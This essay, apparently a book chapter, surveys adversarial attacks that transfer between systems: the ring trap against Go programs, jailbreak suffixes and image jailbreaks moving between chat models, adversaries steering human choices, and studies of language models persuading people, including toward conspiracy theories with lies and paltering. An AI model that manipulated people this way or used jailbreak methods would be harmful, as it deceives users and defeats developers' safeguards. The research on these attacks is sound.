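KataGo usually has plenty of time to escape, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent before the tenth move, and a strong human would also have preferred its position. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until the adversary's move 189. Their Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found a saving move. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated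 its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

Wu has suggested that the network counts some liberties more than once. To evaluate whether a group is safe, the network has to pass information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel back to where it started, and the network may have no way to detect that it has already counted those liberties. The ring would then seem much safer than it is.

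Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They took positions containing a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, choosing changes that had almost no effect on the score, the safety of any group or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. The difference was concentrated in a few components about two thirds of the way through the network. So the ring itself causes the misjudgement, but the experiment doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

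Rings are rare in ordinary games, which helps explain why KataGo hadn't learned to judge them by playing against itself. It may also be why people missed the weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo for three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

### Transfer of the moves and transfer of the idea

The researchers then tested the same adversary, without further training, against two other programs that they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). These rates are far below its 97 per cent win rate against KataGo, but an ordinary player of its strength would have no realistic chance of winning even one game. Both programs evidently had a weakness that the adversary could sometimes exploit.

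The low rates reflect the adversary's limitations more than the programs' resistance to the attack. Against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary still chose its moves by predicting what KataGo would do, so its predictions were repeatedly wrong. A person who understands the trap can adjust when the opponent does something unexpected.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. He is a strong amateur, but far too weak to beat these programs by ordinary play. Using the trap, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was searching with 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the public server, a customised KataGo. He beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used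 the same kind of trap against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

The idea behind the attack therefore transferred very well, even though the fixed attack transferred poorly. An experimenter who had tested only the fixed adversary might have concluded that the weakness was mostly specific to KataGo. Similarly, image classifiers or language models may share a weakness even when attacks transfer between them at low rates.

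The programs are similar to one another, so these results don't show that all skilled Go players share the weakness. The customised KataGo is closely related to the original. The others were trained separately, but the open-source ones use AlphaZero's method and convolutional networks, and the two commercial programs known to be vulnerable, FineArt and Golaxy, probably do too.

### Three attempts at a defence

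KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness with adversarial training, which had also made image classifiers harder to mislead. From December 2022, they started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same trap.

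In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo. They also tried a more thorough defence of their own. In each of nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The table shows how the strongest ring-based adversary trained against each version did, and how much computation its training took as a share of the computation used to train that version.

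| Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits (%) | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits (%) | Adversary's share of computation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 65 | 27 | 13 |
| May 2024 | 75 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds | 59 | 42 | 26 |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained against the adversary that beat the previous version, and that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. A new adversary that formed a larger ring still beat this version. The new adversary was better than the old one, so its wins don't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. Against the older version of KataGo at 65,536 visits, the new adversary won 35 per cent of games and the old one won 27 per cent.

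One adversary found a different weakness. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevented KataGo from taking one back. This worked in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but much less well when KataGo searched more, and it stopped working once the developers added examples to the training.

The nine rounds gave partial protection. The final version of KataGo beat all nine adversaries it had trained against. A fresh adversary won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The fresh adversary's trap was still another ring. To a person, the traps from different rounds look like minor variations, and anyone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the rest. KataGo learned to handle each variation without learning what they have in common.

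Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough varied attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, learning to resist a fixed adversary took little computation, and about 95 per cent of the total went into finding new attacks. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. Because a convolutional network uses small filters, it might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on a large ring. If this were the cause, a transformer might avoid the problem because it can relate distant points directly.

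It didn't. The researchers trained a transformer entirely on its own games, so it shared no training games with KataGo, and estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits without any adjustment. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. (This attack was expensive. Counting its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer.)

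The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution or shared training examples. In the second respect, the Go programs differ from the ImageNet classifiers, which all learned from the same photographs. The programs still share the rules of Go and training by self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces opponents with its own habits and blind spots may never have to learn how to judge a ring. They did not test this by training a strong program another way.

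### Why more search doesn't fix it

More search helps less than one might expect because KataGo evaluates every position in the search with the same network. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, it will usually make the same mistake a few moves later. The search can correct this only by looking far enough ahead to reach the capture or a position that the network evaluates correctly.

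Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary can set a longer trap. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When the fully trained adversary beat KataGo with ten million visits, the mistake came 8.4 moves before. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five, though the researchers had picked positions that were already hard for it.

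KataGo's search is a limited kind of reflection. It checks the consequences of moves but not the network's way of judging groups, which stays fixed during play. A person who lost a large ring of stones would probably look at rings differently in the next game, but KataGo would make the same mistake again unless its developers retrained it.

### Why people see the danger

Tseng and colleagues proposed a test for this sort of failure. An observer who knows everything about the game picks a moment for a person of ordinary skill to take over from the program, with no hint about what is wrong. If people in this position would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program, the program has a weakness that they lack. All the versions of KataGo that the researchers attacked fail this test, as does the transformer. The researchers judge that an amateur could find a correct defence almost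 every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring.

This exploit doesn't work on people, even though they are much worse at Go than the programs. Amateurs learn to judge whether a group is in danger in a way that also works when the group forms a ring. The programs learned a method that is excellent in ordinary positions but fails badly on rings.

A player can resist the trap without understanding it. Partway through training, the adversary used an earlier trap that worked increasingly well on strong versions of KataGo but less and less well on a very weak one. Wang and colleagues think the weak version was making many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save it. Human beginners also capture stones that pose no threat, and Tseng and colleagues point out that they may lose this accidental protection as they improve.

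People may have their own blind spots at Go. The adversary found KataGo's blind spot by playing about a million games against opponents that never learned from their losses. Nobody can run that search against a person, because a person would not play a million games and would start to adapt after losing a few.

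## Attacks on human choice and belief

An attacker who can't search for a person's weaknesses directly can search a model of how people behave instead. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this for three simple tasks in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

1. They recorded people doing the task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far.
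2. They froze that network and trained a second one, the adversary, to steer it by controlling what it saw or earned.
3. They used the trained adversary on new people.

The adversary had to keep its rewards within set limits, just as an attacker altering an image may change each pixel value only slightly. Without those limits, it could simply have rewarded people for one choice and never for the other.

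### Two squares with equal rewards

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a left square and a right square. A smiling face meant they had earned a cent, and a sad face meant they had earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay, in order to make people prefer one square, the target. Over the whole task, it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square.

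The task came from an academic competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) set up in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The competition was meant to test whether quantitative models of choice are a more efficient way to influence people than general psychological principles. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to the competition's data on 484 people.

The adversary learned to put rewards on the target when a person seemed likely to choose it. It used up the other square's rewards when the person seemed unlikely to choose that square and see them. Someone who always chose the target would receive all 25 of its rewards and never discover that the other square had just as many.

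The 157 new people chose the target on 70 per cent of trials on average. The researchers compared this with the even split that equal rewards might suggest, not with people who received rewards at random. The adversary achieved 76.4 per cent against the network that imitated people, so about three quarters of the bias beyond an even split carried over to real people.

It is debatable whether these people made a mistake. They were wrong if they believed the target held more rewards. But they really had received rewards more often when they chose it, and they couldn't see what the other square would have given them.

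### Badly timed trials and a calculating partner

The second task defines errors more clearly. On each of 350 trials, people saw one of two shapes. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which appeared on 90 per cent of trials, and do nothing for the rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shape appeared. It received no information about people's responses, so it applied the same rule to everyone. This makes the experiment the closest of the three to a universal attack.

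After training on a model of 770 people, the adversary put more of the rare trials towards the end, when those people had been more likely to press the bar by mistake. The weakness it exploited was flagging attention, which is fairly ordinary. The 139 new people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the rare trials came at random. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the people in the random condition had taken part earlier, so some of it could reflect a difference between the groups.

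The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round an investor receives 20 units and passes any amount $I$ to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee returns a share $s$ of the result. The investor finishes the round with

$$20 - I + 3sI,$$

so investing is worthwhile only if the trustee returns more than a third. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee.

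Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments, then trained two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to equalize the two players' total earnings. The selfish adversary made large repayments at first, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 new people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, left a smaller earnings gap between the players than either the selfish adversary or random repayment.

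Both adversaries relied on people's tendency to invest more after a good repayment. This tendency loses people money when the trustee is selfish but helps produce a fair result when the trustee is fair, so it is hard to call it a defect in itself.

### What carried over, and from what

These are transfer attacks in the usual sense, since the source model is a network, the target is a person, and the attacker never examined the target. But this network had learned from people's choices, whereas the networks used to alter the pictures had learned to name photographs. The results are therefore more like the transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, where an attack on an imitation worked on the original. They show that different people share weaknesses and that a model trained on people's behaviour can be used to find them, but they are much weaker evidence that people and machines share weaknesses.

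One comparison in the study suggests that people and a simple learning algorithm may not share the same weaknesses. The researchers trained another adversary to exploit Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each choice pays and adjusts it after every reward. In simulations, this adversary produced a bias of about 74 per cent in Q-learners but only 58.1 per cent in the network that imitated people. The adversary trained on the human data produced a bias of only 55.2 per cent in Q-learners. Measured from the 50 per cent baseline, between a fifth and a third of the effect carried over to the other learner. People and Q-learners both learn from reward and faced the same task, but the most effective ways of misleading them were quite different.

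The tasks limit what these results show about ordinary life. The adversary controlled all the information people received, and they chose from a few fixed responses with a few cents at stake and nobody to ask for advice. The networks that imitated people had at most ten units in their main layer. A model of someone choosing a pension or a political party would have to take in far more information, with less data on each kind of situation. An adversary also tends to push a model into situations unlike those in its training data, where it may predict people's behavior poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to avoid this problem, which would probably be worse in a richer task.

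### How far conversation moves opinion

Language models can be used to try something similar on beliefs. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a researcher who helped test altered pictures on people worries that AI could generate video, sound and text to manipulate a particular person. Text is the best studied of these.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss politics with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for a set position, then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points towards the position it argued for, and an earlier version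 moved them 8.6 points. Reading a 200-word message was roughly two thirds as effective as having a conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift.

The same study used a method much like that of Dezfouli and colleagues, on a larger scale. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. They then had a language model write at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. When tested on new people, this method made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive and commercial models about 0.6 points more persuasive on average. A model of how people respond can therefore help an attacker influence beliefs as well as button presses, although the language models achieved most of their persuasive effect without it.

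*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people on ten political issues. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion about 13 points more than a neutral chat did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
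| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved so little that it could have been due to chance. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. This restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

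The effect extended to donations. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 participants rated the issues again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

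### Does the same message work on everyone?

In persuasion, the equivalent of a universal attack would be one message that works on most people. Tailoring such a message to its reader would add little, so the benefit of tailoring is a useful but indirect test of whether such messages exist.

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tailored a model's conversations to each person in three ways. They told the model about the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that included personal details, or used those details to choose among its replies. A typical conversation in the study moved opinion by 9.4 points. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

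Written messages gave a similar result in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), which had GPT-4 write about four political issues with or without details such as the reader's age and politics. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. On two of the issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO, the untailored messages did significantly better. Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader made no clear difference.

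Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on education with 1,819. A generic message, a tailored message and two kinds of conversation each moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more persuasive than the others. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, so they might have missed a one-point benefit from tailoring, which would have been at least a quarter of the total effect.

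There is also evidence that tailoring works. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that this advantage persisted despite a pop-up warning. Personality may be more useful to a persuader than age or party. Even in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages about NATO worked much better when they fitted the reader's real details (5.6 points) than when they fitted false ones (1.0). In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result doesn't rule out a benefit from personalisation and said they expected other experiments to find one.

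A small benefit from tailoring does not quite show that an attack is universal. A model in conversation responds to what each person says, so the conversation is partly tailored even when nobody has asked for tailoring. Argyle and colleagues' generic messages also varied in wording from one reader to the next. A kind of argument worked on many people, like the idea behind the ring trap in Go, rather than a fixed string. And an average shift of ten points could mean that everybody moved by ten, or that a fifth of people moved by fifty and the rest did not move.

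In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each person was unsure about. They then used people's characteristics to estimate how much each person's belief would differ depending on which side the model argued. The estimated gap was 39.1 points for the most easily moved quarter of people and 17.5 points for the least easily moved quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to move, and frequent users of AI were harder to move, but age and political identity made no reliable difference. Some individuals may not have moved at all, but the gap in the most resistant quarter suggests that susceptibility is widespread, which is a loose kind of universality.

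### Persuasion and exploitation

A shift in people's opinions is evidence of a shared exploit only if the same sort of message would have changed their minds whether or not it was true. If accurate evidence leads someone to give up a false belief, that is a correction rather than an attack.

In experiments that come close to testing this directly, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. The models were allowed to lie in most conditions. The table shows how much people's belief changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

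| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it increased belief in the theory when arguing for it about as much as it reduced belief when arguing against it. In the experiment without safeguards, people rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against. GPT-5.2, however, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to support it, and belief fell by 14 points. This difference comes from the model's behaviour, so it is not evidence about people's ability to resist persuasion.

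By the definition of a shared exploit, the misleading conversations qualify. They made many people err in the same direction, judged by a standard outside those people. It is less clear that the people reasoned badly. Someone who is told about a leaked document, and has no way to check whether it exists, has some reason to become more suspicious. The size of the shift is also modest for what they heard. Treating the average as if it were one person, belief rose from about 55 to 69 per cent in the experiment without safeguards, which multiplies the odds by

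$$\frac{0.69/0.31}{0.55/0.45} \approx 1.8.$$

A conversation with about 13 relevant factual claims had the same effect on belief as a single piece of evidence that is almost twice as likely to turn up if the theory is true as if it is false. People evidently discounted most of the model's claims, but they discounted true and false ones about equally.

Truth made some difference to how far people were persuaded. Without safeguards, arguments against a theory shifted the beliefs of 16 per cent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour. When a second model rebutted the false claims after the misleading conversations, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. In the experiment with four newer models, hearing the case against a theory also made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while the case in favour had a much smaller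 effect on sharing.

Accurate information can reduce false beliefs. GPT-4o reduced belief about as well when told to argue accurately, and only 4 per cent of its claims against the theories were then clearly false. Costello and two co-authors had reported lasting reductions of this kind in 2024, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events still in progress. However, the misleading conversations also succeeded, so people may be responding to anything that resembles good evidence.

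Models can also become more persuasive but less accurate without anyone asking them to lie. In the 2025 political experiments, the March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the earlier version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Instructing it to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive still, but reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. Choosing the replies predicted to be most persuasive also slightly lowered the accuracy of the Llama models.

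The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but that inaccurate claims gave no additional advantage once they controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one Llama model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

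In the 2026 comparison with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal changes in opinion. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of what they heard that was inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also treat the number of arguments itself as a sign that the case is strong. Only this last explanation would clearly be a flaw in reasoning, and testing it would require varying the number of claims while keeping the strength of the evidence the same.

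Some misleading arguments contain hardly any false claims. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue accurately, it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points. It could do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is called paltering. The people choosing between two squares were in a similar position, because every reward they saw was real but the adversary had arranged which ones they would see. Both attacks exploited what people had no chance to see, and any learner with the same restricted view might be misled similarly, however different its mind.

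## What the cases show about minds in general

The best evidence for a weakness shared by all minds would be a single fixed attack that misled systems with almost nothing in common, on questions whose answers could be checked independently of those systems. No experiment so far has produced such an attack, though several come close in some respects.

| Attack | What the systems shared | Universal? | Transfer | Did an outside standard show an error? |
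|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern, six ImageNet classifiers | Photographs, labels, convolutional design | Yes | Changed 39 to 74% of labels | Yes, people's labels for the unaltered photographs |
| One pattern, CLIP encoders | Training method, some of the data | Yes | Removed 69 to 76% of accuracy | Yes, the same |
| One added word, sentence-pair classifiers | Training sentences, some of the design | Yes | As strong on the target as on one of the sources | Mostly, though a negative word can change the right answer |
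| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco, commercial chat models | Largely unknown, but Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT | Yes | Worked on 2 to 47% of requests | Yes, the developers' rules |
| Suffixes, 13 open chat models | Sometimes family, design or data | On some models | Not consistent | Yes, the same |
| Jailbreak images, vision-language models | Often an image encoder or a language model | Yes | Almost none, except between close relatives | Yes, the same |
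| Altered photographs, networks to people | Everyday scenes, the task of naming things | No | Slight (52% of people's choices went the predicted way, against 85.3% of a network's) | For flashed pictures only |
| Ring trap, Go programs | Rules, training by self-play | Yes, over games | Rare for the fixed adversary, common for people using the idea | Yes, the final score |
| Steered choices, a network to people | The network had learned from people's choices | In one task of three | About three quarters of the bias in one task | Clearly in one task |
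| Misleading conversations, people | Being human | Loosely | Raised average belief by 12 to 23 points | Mostly, a fact-check |

The transfer column mixes several measures, so readers can't use it to rank the attacks. But the attacks carried over most strongly between systems with the same training data or training method, and only slightly between photograph classifiers and people, which have much less in common with each other.

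### The argument in premises

People who draw conclusions about other minds from these results seem to rely on something like the following argument:

1. Attacks transfer among separately trained systems.
2. They transfer because the systems learned from similar data.
3. Other minds, including people, also learn from similar data.
4. So those minds share the exploits.

Only some attacks transfer, so the premise should be limited to the claim that some attacks transfer between some systems. From that, we can conclude only that other minds may share some of the exploits. The words "separately trained" also make the evidence sound broader than it is.

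### Twenty models, far fewer observations

Suppose an attack works on all of twenty models. How much this tells us about a twenty-first depends on how independent the twenty were. Statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. If $n$ observations each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

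$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

An average of $m$ independent observations has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of observations, a formula that researchers usually credit to the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, twenty models give as much information as $20/16.2$, or about 1.2, independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they give as much as $20/6.7$, or about 3. Testing more models hardly helps, because the effective number of independent models, $n_{\text{eff}}$, can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.8.

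Those correlations are only illustrations, but researchers have measured the correlation for ordinary mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers classify 1,000 sentence pairs, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

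Other panels look similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open models, so together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent models. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 0.36 among 21 judges, some of them from the same model family, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Repeating a question to the same model adds even less. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from a single model provided only as much evidence as one to two independent ratings.

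Choosing models from different developers removes only some of this dependence. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. On Kohli's main task the gap was much smaller, with correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Some shared errors could come from questions that are hard for everyone, but Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall. However, that test measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so it may have missed questions that are hard for language models but easy for people.

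Kohli also estimated that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This may not mean that people's errors are more varied. The majority answer counted as correct, so any mistake that most people made went uncounted.

None of these figures measures vulnerability to attack, and the formula needs care when applied to it. If twenty related models all fail on the same input, that is good evidence that models of that kind share a weakness, and a shared weakness would produce a high correlation. Conclusions about a mind of another kind are less reliable. The formula covers only how precise an average is, not whether the sample represents other kinds of mind, and even twenty fully independent image classifiers would be a sample only of image classifiers.

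Buckner recommends triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers ask the same question in several quite different ways and give more credit to an answer that keeps coming up. A feature that many learning methods pick out is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. But he points out that researchers don't yet know which design choices produce which features, so they can't be sure they have varied the right ones.

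### Data, ancestry or training method?

The evidence that data causes shared weaknesses is strongest where researchers built an attack from the data alone, as Tramèr and colleagues did for digits and Wallace and colleagues did for sentence pairs. In experiments on people, altered photographs also produced a small bias. People share no ancestry with image classifiers and did not learn by the same method, so this bias probably comes from what people and networks both see, or from the task of naming it.

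In several other cases, ancestry or training method explains the transfer at least as well as data does.

- The suffixes worked most often on GPT-3.5, whose conversations had helped train Vicuna. Angell and colleagues later found that jailbreaks transferred better to a model from another one that had learned to imitate its harmless answers. In one pair, this training raised the overlap between the two models' nearest neighbours from 0.28 to 0.42. The imitator's training data consisted largely of the other model's answers, so it makes little sense here to ask whether data or ancestry was responsible.
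- Soft prompts, hidden traits and image jailbreaks all passed most readily between models with a common origin. Inheritance explains these results better than data does, because many of the models that resisted had also learned from similar data.
- The Go transformer and KataGo had no training games in common, so self-play may explain why the ring trap works on both. But self-play also produces the games that a program learns from, so the method may matter because it leaves the same gaps in everyone's data.
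- The CLIP encoders had a training method in common as well as some data. A pattern built against ordinary ImageNet classifiers also lowered their accuracy, so the common method can't be the whole explanation.

Learning from similar data isn't enough to make an attack transfer either, as the two sizes of Llama 2 and Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits showed. A better premise is that an attack tends to transfer when both systems have learned to rely on the cue it changes. Learning from the same data makes this more likely, but so does inheriting another system's weights or imitating its answers.

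### Do other minds learn from similar data?

People and image classifiers learn from the same world, but what reaches them depends on their senses and sources. Buckner gives the example of birds whose extra kind of colour receptor lets them see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. An attack that altered only those contrasts might mislead a bird, but no person would notice it. A classifier trained on photographs would miss it too if the camera recorded only the colours that people see.

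Two minds can learn from the same world and still receive different data. If their data differ, the argument needs another reason to expect them to learn the same cues.

### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks learned from different kinds of data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the hypothesis likens pictures and text to those shadows.

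"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, so even a very large one should avoid needlessly complicated ways of fitting the data.

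Huh and colleagues also prove a version for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and one description and neither loses any information. They consider networks that learn to tell which observations occur close together in time. With enough data, such a network represents two observations $a$ and $b$ by vectors $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ that satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} + c,$$

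where $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is pointwise mutual information, the same measure that Wallace and colleagues used to explain their triggers. Because pictures and descriptions correspond one to one in this world, they have the same probabilities, and a network that learns from pictures ends up with the same similarities as one that learns from text.

Real pictures and sentences lose information. For example, Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their evidence from real networks is mixed. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to image models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

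The score is the average share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common. With ten neighbours for each example, a score of 0.16 means that fewer than two of the ten match on average. For the 1,024 examples used in a later replication, two unrelated representations would score $10/1{,}023$, or about 0.01. Image and language models therefore share far more neighbours than they would by chance, but most of their neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

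### What converges, according to the critics

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the apparent convergence is a statistical artefact. On some measures, networks with more dimensions look more alike even if they are unrelated. This problem also affected the alignment scores in Gupta and colleagues' study of internal attacks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper networks give them more chances to find a good one.

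Their correction is to shuffle the examples, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and recompute the best match many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed, the corrected version of a score $s$ is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and one standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the share of nearest neighbours in common stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the pairs matched more closely in which examples were neighbours, though not in how far apart those examples were. They concluded that capable networks converge on local relationships between examples, and found little evidence that they converge on a single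 overall structure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) continues the dispute, pointing out that Gröger and colleagues' local and overall measures differed in more than scale. The local measure used only which examples were neighbours, while the overall measures also depended on numerical similarities. The paper introduces an overall measure that compares which examples are linked, regardless of how far apart they are. For each network, it joins all the examples into a single tree with the smallest possible total link length, then counts the links that appear in both networks' trees. This overlap survived the correction and generally rose with ability. When the lengths of the links also had to match, the trend weakened, both locally and overall.

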